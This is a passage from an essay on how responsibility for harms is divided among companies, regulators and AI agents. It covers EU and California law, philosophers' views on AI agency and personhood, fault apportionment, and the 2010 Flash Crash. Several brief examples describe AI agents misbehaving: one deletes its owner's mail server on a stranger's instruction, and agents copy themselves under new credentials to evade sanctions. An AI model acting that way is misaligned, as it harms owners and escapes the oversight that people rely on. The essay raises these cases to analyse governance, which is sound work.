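The amended Act deals with part of this. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a company that repurposes a system for high-risk use still legally becomes its provider. But the original provider must now cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways of failing, and giving access for testing. The original provider escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A company that does so anyway is then in about as bad a position as Cobbe and colleagues feared,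 though it was warned.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that a problem of many hands remains even when everyone complies with the Act. A deployer has to manage an agent's risks using information from firms further up the chain, which may arrive too late or lack detail. The deployer may also lack the technical means to monitor or override the agent. When agents from different firms interact, anyone managing the risk needs information about all of them, which no participant can collect alone.

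They consider the position of toolmakers perhaps the hardest part. An agent's tools largely determine what it can do, but an outside firm that makes them is neither a model provider nor a system provider. In the example of the agent that sent confidential material to the wrong group, a plugin may have fetched too much, and the Act would apply to its maker mainly through contracts. The EU's AI Office may draw up model terms for these contracts, but nobody would have to use them.

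Duties to monitor also change companies' incentives to look for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence of what a company knew, while minimal monitoring lets it claim ignorance. If a financial regulator makes a bank check its credit-scoring system and the bank finds bias, it may learn that it has also broken the AI Act and data protection law. Companies therefore have a reason not to monitor closely unless they have a firm duty to do so. The AI Act creates such a duty for deployers of high-risk systems, who must monitor them and suspend use when they have reason to suspect a risk.

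### What liability rules add

Liability rules also settle in advance who will have to answer in court. This gives companies a reason to appoint someone to look for defects, although the rules do not assign that duty to anyone.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. European regulators have rejected similar arguments without a special law. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority held it responsible for using the system's results.

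AB 316 removes only this excuse. A company may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault. In a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, Anita Srinivasan imagines one company's agent passing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's agent. Nobody chose this combination, because the agents assembled it while working. She objects that the law does not make clear which of the three companies loses the defence. A court could apply the law to all three, since each developed one of the agents, but each could then blame the other two.

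Srinivasan suggests several ways for legislators to settle this beforehand. They could let the victim recover the full amount from any one of the companies, divide the cost by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility unless it shows otherwise. The presumption would identify a responsible party before any harm occurs, and that developer at least controls how its agent chooses the others. It would not help when the agents belong to rival companies and none of them coordinates the rest.

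The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers must compensate people harmed by a defect even if no one proves the manufacturer was at fault. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. This gives manufacturers a reason to consider interactions before they sell a product.

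However, the directive compensates individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Students who overpaid for a textbook could not claim. The clinics' patients might be able to claim for an injury, but they would have to show that some product was defective, and the four firms were probably only using agents that others had made. The directive may make each product safer without making anyone responsible for what happens when the products interact.

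### Badly managed diffusion

Bleher and Braun (2022) argue in *Diffused responsibility* that if sensible duties can prevent a responsibility gap, AI itself may not be its cause. Their example is a "digital tumour board". Doctors from several specialities normally meet to choose a cancer patient's treatment. The digital version compares the patient with past cases and scores the options. If it recommends surgery for a patient too frail for it, responsibility could fall on the doctor who followed the advice, the hospital, the developers or the software company.

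Bleher and Braun call this a diffusion of responsibility, meaning that several parties could be responsible and there is no settled practice for choosing between them. They think a responsibility gap arises when diffusion is managed badly, so it is a risk of using AI but not a necessary consequence. Hospitals already manage such situations. In Germany, the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the hospital's management for staff and equipment, while a doctor's contract affects who answers for a poor outcome. A patient can still sue the attending doctor for malpractice.

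They also stress that any division of responsibility is provisional. A hospital should revise it as the technology changes, for example if the software starts to advise patients directly. A new division may even be fairer than the old one. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who notes that people hold owners responsible for damage their pets do, although owners do not directly control the animals.

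This is a good argument about hospitals. Before anyone uses the software, managers can decide who checks its recommendations and who looks for errors across many patients, and they can discipline staff who fail to do so. A hospital has managers and a pet usually has an owner, but saying that people managed a diffusion badly implies that somebody was in a position to manage it.

de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, considers people who are not in one organisation. The philosopher Sven Nyholm had proposed questions for finding who is most responsible when a self-driving car does harm. They ask who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works. De Jong replies that each answer may identify a different person. A passenger may choose to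 go to the grocery store while a company's software chooses the route, and the car may crash on the way. The passenger and the programmer each direct the car, but they do not work with each other. Identifying both does not settle how to divide responsibility between them.

A law could still settle that case in advance by making the car company answerable, since only one car is involved. De Jong, following the philosopher John Danaher, warns that people may think it unfair to blame a company for a crash it could hardly have anticipated. That objection is weaker against Thompson's proposal, which would blame an overseer for neglecting a task, not just for being in charge.

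### An overseer for unconnected firms

This view is hardest to apply when a harm arises between unconnected companies, each running its own AI agent. None of the companies can give the others orders, and unless they can organise themselves, they are not even an occasional collection. The overseer would have to come from outside the companies, and the main candidates are the platform where the agents interact, an exchange, and a regulator.

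A platform is often the first to have the relevant information. The marketplace where Alice and Bob sell their textbook can see both prices climbing and could impose a limit, as the operator of the overloaded service could. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more as prices rise, which is the same type of conflict of interest that the rating agencies had. It also sees only its own site, so if Bob's program copies Alice's price from a different marketplace, neither company sees both prices.

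The law can further limit what an overseer can examine. Reed and colleagues describe an investigation by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, into the social network X. Ofcom could examine whether X had dealt with the risk of its users encountering illegal AI-generated images, but not how X's sister service, the chatbot Grok, created images when people used it separately. An overseer with authority over only one platform will miss harms that begin outside it.

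An exchange is better placed than an open website because it can choose its members, set conditions for joining and halt trading. Those powers depend on membership, so a site that lets anyone's agent in would have to check who owns each agent and exclude owners who refuse to follow its rules. Few sites are likely to do this without a legal requirement, because they would lose users. Even an exchange can monitor only the trades that take place on it.

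Regulators can cover many platforms and firms at once. Reed and colleagues discuss a risk that only such a body could easily see. Firms whose agents run on similar models, trained on overlapping data, may adopt the same strategy without any contact. In a financial market, they might all sell together. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, recommended that the regulator develop its own AI systems to supervise firms and look for patterns across them.

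British financial regulation already contains much of what Thompson wants. Certain senior managers are personally responsible for meeting the regulator's requirements, so there are named people to blame. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and submit to an annual review. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to receive this status by the end of the year. But the managers answer only for their own firms, and the suppliers mainly for the resilience of their own services. If the firms' agents interact badly while every service works as it should, the regulator would have to notice the problem itself.

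Regulators may not know enough to assign duties in advance. Reed and colleagues doubt that they have, or can obtain, sufficient knowledge of how firms' uses of autonomous AI create risks. They suggest that the expertise needed may exist only among the staff of the major AI providers, and that the law might require those companies to do the analysis. The overseers would then have the knowledge but lack independence, since they would work for companies whose products they were judging.

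Staffing figures illustrate the same difficulty. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, employs about 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of agents. The AI Office's base pay for senior technical staff is $52,000 to $109,000, while leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 for comparable work in Europe. The companies' home governments outside the EU may also resist the office's rules, and different countries' rules may conflict.

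No single candidate therefore meets both of Thompson's requirements, but he recommends dividing conflicting tasks between bodies and adding others to check them. A law could require each large platform to name a person who watches for harmful interactions and has the authority to stop them. A public regulator could set the standard, receive the records and compare platforms, much as the rating board would have overseen the agencies without rating any bonds. Gardhouse and colleagues propose a step in this direction, in which the AI Office or another central body would pool the information that companies already supply under the Act.

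Under such a law, the person named at the marketplace could not excuse a week of rising textbook prices by saying that Alice and Bob had set them. Some harmful interactions would still surprise a diligent overseer, and nobody would be to blame for those.

The arrangement fails where agents deal with one another directly across the open internet and no company hosts them. Only legislators could create an overseer there, and they would have to agree across borders to give it enough authority. By Thompson's test, they become responsible for leaving the defect in place once they know about it and can correct it. Researchers have already described harms of this type, so legislators would find it harder to claim ignorance than the firms would.

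## Whether AI systems count among the hands

An AI agent on the open internet may have no hosting platform and sometimes no identifiable owner. Some writers therefore propose counting the agent itself among the hands. Whether it belongs there depends on three questions that people often treat as one: whether an AI system is a cause of the harm, whether it is an agent, and whether it can bear responsibility.

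Whether an AI system caused a harm, whether it is an agent, and whether it is to blame or liable are separate questions that can have different answers. The AI agent that deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request was a cause of the loss, since the server would otherwise have survived. It is also natural to call it an agent, because it carried out the deletion with little direction. But this does not show that it deserves blame or owes its owner a new server. Similarly, when a dog bites a visitor without anyone telling it to, the visitor still sends the doctor's bill to the dog's owner. "The computer did it" can therefore be true as a statement about causes and still wrongly shift blame from people to the computer.

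### Many things

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Mark Coeckelbergh adds "many things" to the problem of many hands. An AI product combines many technologies, and any of them, or a connection between two of them, can contribute to a harm. A malfunctioning sensor seems to have contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018. The sensor was not AI, but it supplied the aircraft's software with data. Coeckelbergh notes that it is often unclear whether "the AI" caused a problem, or where the AI ends and the other technology begins.

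Objects can influence what people do without determining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lock that stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Some drivers defeated early versions with an air pump. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks such a case involves three kinds of agency, the driver's, the designer's and the lock's, and that none can be reduced to the others.

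Coeckelbergh accepts that AI systems may have some agency, but he holds that only humans can be responsible. In his view, an AI system lacks freedom and consciousness, so it makes no sense to ask whether it acted voluntarily or knew what it was doing. He calls AI systems "a-responsible", meaning they can be neither responsible nor irresponsible. He states this as an assumption and does not defend it at length.

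On Coeckelbergh's view, counting things as causes lengthens the list of people who may have to answer for an outcome. An investigator can trace a sensor, for example, to whoever made it, whoever maintained it and whoever designed the software that relied on it. But Coeckelbergh concedes that some systems, such as automatic missile defences, act too fast for anyone to intervene, and he asks whether society should use them at all.

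### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that an artificial agent can do moral good or evil without having a mind. To qualify, it must be interactive, autonomous and adaptive (able to change the rules by which it acts). Floridi later set much the same conditions for the members of his networks. Bob's program for pricing textbooks is interactive, but it would not qualify because it follows one fixed rule and so is not adaptive. An agent that revises its pricing strategy as it learns might qualify.

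Floridi and Sanders apply the test at a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider, and this choice can decide the result. Someone who sees only the prices may find a program adaptive, while its programmer sees that it always follows one fixed rule.

They then separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable in their sense if others may correct or censure it, whereas Bovens uses the word to mean having to explain oneself. A dog can be the source of a good action, such as saving a life in a search and rescue, or a bad one, such as damaging property. People train or punish dogs without thinking them morally responsible. In the same way, people could modify or delete an artificial agent that behaves badly, even when they cannot divide responsibility among the humans behind it. *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later summary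 of the position, uses the phrase "mind-less morality" and presents it as a way to avoid the question of whether machines have mental states.

Other philosophers have kept closer to the ordinary idea of a responsible agent and asked what a machine would need to become one. Daniel Dennett suggested that it would need beliefs about its own beliefs, like those of the fictional computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. John Sullins argued that a robot would be a full moral agent if it could do a nurse's work unsupervised and understood its duties within the health system. Critics reply that a machine cannot suffer and so cannot be punished, or that it cannot understand what moral statements mean. According to the encyclopedia, last revised in 2023, most philosophers agree that current systems are not moral agents in any sense that would make them responsible.

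These objections do little to weaken the position of Floridi and Sanders, who never claimed that machines deserve punishment. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing ethics, raises a more serious objection. She argues that calling a program an independent moral agent separates it from the people who made and deployed it, and leaves open who should deal with its failures and make amends. Deleting the agent that destroyed the mail server might prevent a second loss, but it would not restore the server or explain why the agent was able to delete the server and why it obeyed a stranger.

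Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, thinks that societies choose whom to treat as moral agents, and she sees no good reason to choose machines. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* applies similar reasoning to responsibility gaps. On this view, when people release agents for which no human can fairly answer, the gap results from a human decision to trust the learning algorithms and do without the practices that assign responsibility. This is persuasive when a known company released the agent recently, but it helps a victim less when nobody can find whoever made the decision.

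### Agents that a court could address

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, set aside the question of what an AI system really is and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society grants for practical reasons and can split up. A company, for example, can own property and appear in court but cannot vote. An AI agent could likewise be open to legal sanctions without having a right to welfare, and without anyone thinking it conscious.

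Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. They compare it to a ship, which can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a court proceed against the ship itself, and sell the ship or its cargo if the owner does not come forward to satisfy the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's operating funds or order a halt to its software.

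A simpler rule would require every agent to have a registered human or corporate owner. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this is enough. An owner may die or hide behind anonymous companies, and one who is found may argue that nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the agent did. Legislators could answer that argument by making owners strictly liable, so the case for personhood rests mainly on agents whose owners nobody can find.

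Even then, a victim could recover nothing from an agent with an empty account, whereas a ship has value whoever owns it. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with. Owners would have to provide an agent with capital or insurance to cover possible damage. But the Roman fund also capped what the owner had to pay, and a low cap would let a company keep an agent's profits while leaving most of its damage to others.

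An agent could also escape a sanction by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the directors of a failed company may start another to avoid its debts. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose registering agents under identities they cannot transfer, and having model providers refuse to serve unregistered agents. They describe one kind of punishment that applies only to the offending agent, such as cancelling its registration, and another that also puts milder sanctions on the agents that supervised it or worked beside it, so that they have a reason to watch one another.

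All of this needs human organisations to keep the register and enforce it. A registrar that can refuse agents without insurance could also refuse agents without owners, but an owner could still die after the agent is registered. The proposal is therefore most useful as a fallback for orphaned agents. Like strict liability, it would fill a gap in liability but not in blame. Leibo and colleagues would not count that as a defect, since they care about what a label lets a society do.

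### When several agents count as one

Counting AI systems requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent if treating it as a single agent pursuing a goal accurately predicts its behaviour, including when circumstances change. The members don't need a leader or even a shared aim. The paper's examples include a jazz band improvising and a school of fish avoiding a predator.

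Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to a common design in machine learning. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" chooses the actions that the critic rates highly. The critic aims only for accurate predictions and the actor only for high ratings, so neither aims for reward, yet the pair behaves as if it were seeking reward. They prove, for a one-step version, that a simpler model with one reward-seeking agent faithfully summarises the two-part model, so it correctly predicts the effects of changing the parts.

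They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. They compared its errors with those of a forecast that nothing would change.

| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error if nothing changes | Improvement |
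|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The same citizens can look like one agent under one voting rule and not under another. The failure in the last row may partly reflect how hard it is to fit any model to a random draw. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and have not yet measured real groups of AI agents this way.

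One of their theorems is relevant to the textbook case. Anything counts as an agent if every outcome would satisfy its supposed goal equally well, so they look for agents whose behaviour responds to circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group is not such an agent if none of its parts ever changes its strategy in response to anything else. Alice's program changes its price every day, but its rule never changes, and neither does Bob's. Although the pair looks as if it is trying to raise prices, it would go on raising them even if every student stopped buying, which no seller pursuing profit would do. But if pricing agents that learn from their sales adjust to one another until they keep prices high together, a model of one monopolist might predict their behaviour better than a model of several competitors.

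Passing the test does not make a group responsible, any more than a school of fish is. But the result matters for the programs' owners, because each may have set a harmless goal for one program while the group pursues a goal that none of them chose. Until someone shows the owners that the group behaves this way, they have a better excuse than Alice and Bob, because anyone could have predicted the outcome of Alice and Bob's two rules by multiplying them together. Correcting a single program may also achieve little if the others adapt.

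### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

The number of machines matters most if responsibility is a fixed total, so that a larger share for one party leaves less for the rest. In Hu and colleagues' formula for AI agents, the shares add up to 1, whereas under Floridi's faultless responsibility each contributor is fully responsible.

At a workshop in March 2010, an informal group of philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and practitioners began a document called "The Rules", which takes a position on this question. Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, reported that 50 people had helped to write it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012) print a version with five rules in a longer article of the same title. Under the first rule, the people who design, develop, deploy or knowingly use a computing artefact share responsibility for it and its foreseeable effects.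 Under the second, this shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game", which is close to Davis's view that blame need not shrink as more people take part.

The rule is about adding people, but its reasoning also applies to machines. If a person's responsibility depends on what they did and could foresee, adding a machine changes that responsibility only by changing what they did or could foresee.

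Suppose an AI system reproduces a confidential manuscript, causing a loss of $100,000. The victim was a little careless, and the company that deployed the system and the user were more careless. Someone who counts the AI system as a party at fault assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. Now suppose the deployer had added a second AI system to filter out confidential text, and that system also failed and is also assigned 15 per cent. In the table, the human shares stay in the same proportion to one another, each party pays only its own share, and nobody can collect from a machine.

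| AI systems counted | Victim | Deployer | User | AI systems | Victim can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 47% | 41% | 0% | $88,000 |
| One | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | $75,000 |
| Two | 8% | 33% | 29% | 30% | $62,000 |

The deployer's bill falls from $47,000 to $33,000, although its conduct is no better. Under this rule, a company could reduce what it owes by putting more machines between itself and the harm.

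Without a fixed sum, one would rate each person separately, say from 0 to 100, by what that person did and knew. The victim might rate 20, the deployer 80 and the user 70. These ratings need not add up to a set total, and they stay the same however many machines one counts. The deployer's rating would fall if the filter was a sensible precaution that failed unexpectedly, but not if the deployer knew the filter was useless. Under the fixed sum, even a useless filter lowers the deployer's share.

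One advantage of the fixed sum is that all of the responsibility is always assigned. If each person's rating depends on what that person could foresee, every rating can be zero, and then nobody is to blame. Compensation is also a fixed sum in practice, because the victim lost $100,000 and should not collect more. A legal system that rejects the fixed sum for blame still has to divide the compensation.

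US law assigns no share of fault to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person, but people acting as jurors sometimes do. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. Of the 190 who passed a check on both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. These jurors were hardly more likely than the others to think that AI systems can plan or feel, so blaming a machine does not seem to require believing it has a mind. One juror assigned 65 per cent of the fault to a system that had deleted business data and none to the company behind it.

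The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the division in the manuscript example. One moved the system's whole 15 per cent to the deployer. Another raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user, which left the deployer with less than before. In 73 per cent of the 97 divisions that had blamed an AI system, the victim or the user took on some of its share. Under a more lenient standard, which counts only increases beyond proportional scaling, the figure was 27 per cent of 95 divisions.

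The form required every division to add up to 100, so the experiment cannot show that people think of blame as a fixed sum. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) suggests that they do not. People who justified their judgements by stressing an AI system's agency blamed its developers more than other people did, and people who rejected blaming machines tended to blame developers less. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed sum unless the user's share shrank to match.

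Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, which lets the victim collect everything owed from any one party at fault. Under the shares set by the juror who gave the victim 25 per cent, if the user has no money, the victim would receive $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. But the victim would still be $15,000 worse off than if the deployer had taken on the system's share, because the rule does not change the victim's own percentage.

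Employment law offers a way to prevent that loss. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer, and the court added the two together. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, jurors could assign it a share of the fault, and its deployer would be liable for that share. The victim of the leaked manuscript would still have a claim to $90,000, however many of the deployer's AI systems the jury found at fault. This works only if the court can identify the deployer, so it would not help the victim of an agent with no owner.

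## Who was blamed for the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was a real case in which automated programs belonging to unconnected firms reacted to one another and caused harm. About 250 firms traded the futures contract at the centre of the crash between 2 p.m. and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. People have since blamed a mutual fund company, high-frequency traders, the exchanges, delayed market data and a trader working from his parents' house near London.

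### What happened that afternoon

The fullest account is a joint report completed at the end of September 2010 by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted the report's summary. All times are Eastern.

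The day began with bad news about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5 per cent. Buyers were also becoming scarce in the E-mini, a futures contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a later date for a price set now. The E-mini's depth, the total value of orders waiting to buy, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion, so the market could absorb less selling.

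At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It owned a large portfolio of shares and wanted a hedge, a position that would gain value if the shares fell. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-minis while selling shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. These trades spread the selling from the futures market to the share market.

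By 2:41 p.m. the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, about a third of all trading. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3 per cent. Then, in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but ended up with only about 200 more. The investigators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those seconds, and the orders waiting to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

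At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders can place, change and cancel orders during such a pause, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new price. The E-mini reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising.

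The worst prices for individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and the systems stopped at about 2:45 p.m. Sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders, which small investors place to sell a share automatically if it drops to a set price. Some of these orders met only stub quotes, token offers to buy for as little as a penny that firms post because they must always quote some price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) in *The Flash Crash*, a different study with the same main title.

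At its lowest point the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The Dow closed down 348 points. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening.

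### The fund

About a week after the crash, Reuters identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas company (Barr 2010, *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm*). The company replied that it had only been hedging. The regulators' staffs never named it, but their report centres on its order. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought the report showed that "there was no one culprit", but in *Crash Cart* (Chilton 2010) he too described the markets going into shock when one institution's program started selling.

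The main evidence against the fund is how it sold. On an earlier occasion, it had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, combining manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume. On 6 May it used a single program that took account only of volume, and the sale took 20 minutes.

CME Group (2010) defended the fund on the day the regulators published their report, calling its orders legitimate and consistent with market practice. The orders made up 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini trading, and the fund sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

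This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume. If trading doubles from one minute to the next, sales equal to 9 per cent of the earlier volume are only 4.5 per cent of the new volume. We would therefore expect a program that was selling faster and faster to have a low share during a surge of trading. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the report, said in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), that the fund's sales did not line up with every price move, and that the order did its damage mostly by changing how other traders' programs behaved over the following minutes.

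A rough calculation suggests that the fund passes the but-for test. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., what the regulators called fundamental sellers, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings rather than trade in and out within minutes, sold more than 80,000 contracts net. Fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts, and without it the remaining sales of about 45,000 would have been fewer than the buyers took. But the other fundamental sellers as a group pass the same test, since the fund's 35,000 contracts alone would also have found enough buyers, and nobody has accused that group of anything. The calculation also assumes that the buyers would have bought as much had prices not been falling, which is doubtful.

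Aldrich and colleagues found further support for the regulators' account. They compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when markets were also anxious and the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices on 9 August moved similarly over the same hour of the afternoon but did not suddenly plunge, so nervous, busy markets do not seem to be enough to cause a crash. The researchers also built a simulation in which a large sell order placed in poor conditions produces a flash crash without any news. They warn that nobody can rerun the day or inspect the programs that were trading, so any statement about what caused the crash is uncertain.

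Whether the fund should have foreseen the harm depends on how broadly one describes it. The fund could reasonably have expected that selling 75,000 contracts without a price limit on a bad day would push the price down. By mid-afternoon, there were buy orders for fewer than 50,000 contracts. But, as Berman noted, the orders closest to the current price, which traders could see, had stayed steady all day, and only the full set of orders showed how thin the market had become. It is much harder to argue that the fund should have expected Accenture shares to sell for a penny. *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, *Management Science*) also found that such a crash can be extremely costly for the large seller. This suggests that the fund did not foresee the crash, but it doesn't show that the fund was unable to.

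The fund also had a reasonable alternative, because it had used one before. That makes it responsible, under Braham and van Hees's avoidance condition, at least for the drop in the E-mini. No regulator charged it with an offence.

### The high-frequency traders

Many people in finance first blamed high-frequency traders. In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers said that "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" was the main contributor to that day's volatility. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, head of the market-data company Nanex, called the fund's program a red herring and blamed a single trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the buy orders at ten price levels.

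Nanex also argued that the fund could not have pushed the price down because it sold only at its own asking prices, never at the prices buyers were already offering. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that about half the fund's orders were market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available. Menkveld and Yueshen had data from the fund itself, so they are more likely to be right.

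The best defence of the high-frequency traders comes from Kirilenko and colleagues' own study. They had records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the account behind each one. They classified an account as an intermediary if its holdings stayed small and repeatedly returned to about the same level on the first three days, then followed those accounts through the crash. The intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. The high-frequency traders also adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as before it, while the slower intermediaries' usual pattern broke down when prices fell. Slides for an early version of the study, *The Flash Crash*, state flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

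This shows that the high-frequency traders traded as they usually did, but their usual trading may still have done harm. Selling within seconds of buying does little damage when long-term buyers are waiting. Few were waiting on 6 May, and the resales raised the trading volume that the fund's program relied on. The regulators' account does not independently confirm the study, because it drew partly on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

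Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the dollar value traded in the share market, about the same as on other days. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m., their programs shifted from a roughly neutral position to selling on balance, as most traders were doing. He rejected the claim that they started a wave of selling, but concluded that they "did ride that wave down". The FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), an industry body for such firms, welcomed the joint report and praised its thoroughness.

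A single high-frequency trader probably fails the but-for test. If one firm had been absent, others with similar programs would have bought and resold the same contracts, unless Hunsader is right about his one trader. High-frequency traders as a group are harder to judge, because without them there would have been no hot-potato trading to speed up the fund's program, but the fund would also have lost its first buyers. The NESS test is easier for a single firm to meet, because any resales that added to the fall were part of some combination of sales just large enough to cause it.

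These firms have a better defence, which is that they could not have foreseen the crash. E-mini traders do not know who is on the other side of a trade, and CME Group stressed that nobody else knew the size of the fund's order. Each firm knew its own limit on holdings and could guess that its rivals had similar limits, but it could not have guessed that a seller of 75,000 contracts was about to test all those limits at once. The E-mini market also does not oblige anyone to keep buying. To avoid contributing to the crash, a firm would have had to keep contracts that were rapidly losing value, and few people would call that a reasonable demand.

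Firms that withdrew from the share market have a similar defence. Many told SEC interviewers in the summer of 2010 that they had stopped because they had reached their risk limits, or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Berman was startled that nobody would put up $25 million to buy shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, when they were down 23 per cent. The shares fell another 13 points before recovering. Stopping was prudent for each firm. The regulators noted that one firm's withdrawal might have had little effect, but many withdrawing together can cause a crisis.

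### The exchanges and their pauses

When a share's price moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it so that people on its trading floor could add orders. The all-electronic exchanges had no such rule, and they could bypass New York if they thought its systems were failing. According to The Trade, an industry magazine, many people thought that New York had accelerated the selling elsewhere by slowing trading when other exchanges did not. Berman expected to hear the same complaint in the interviews, but the firms that had traded at absurd prices generally told him that the slowdown had not prevented them from trading.

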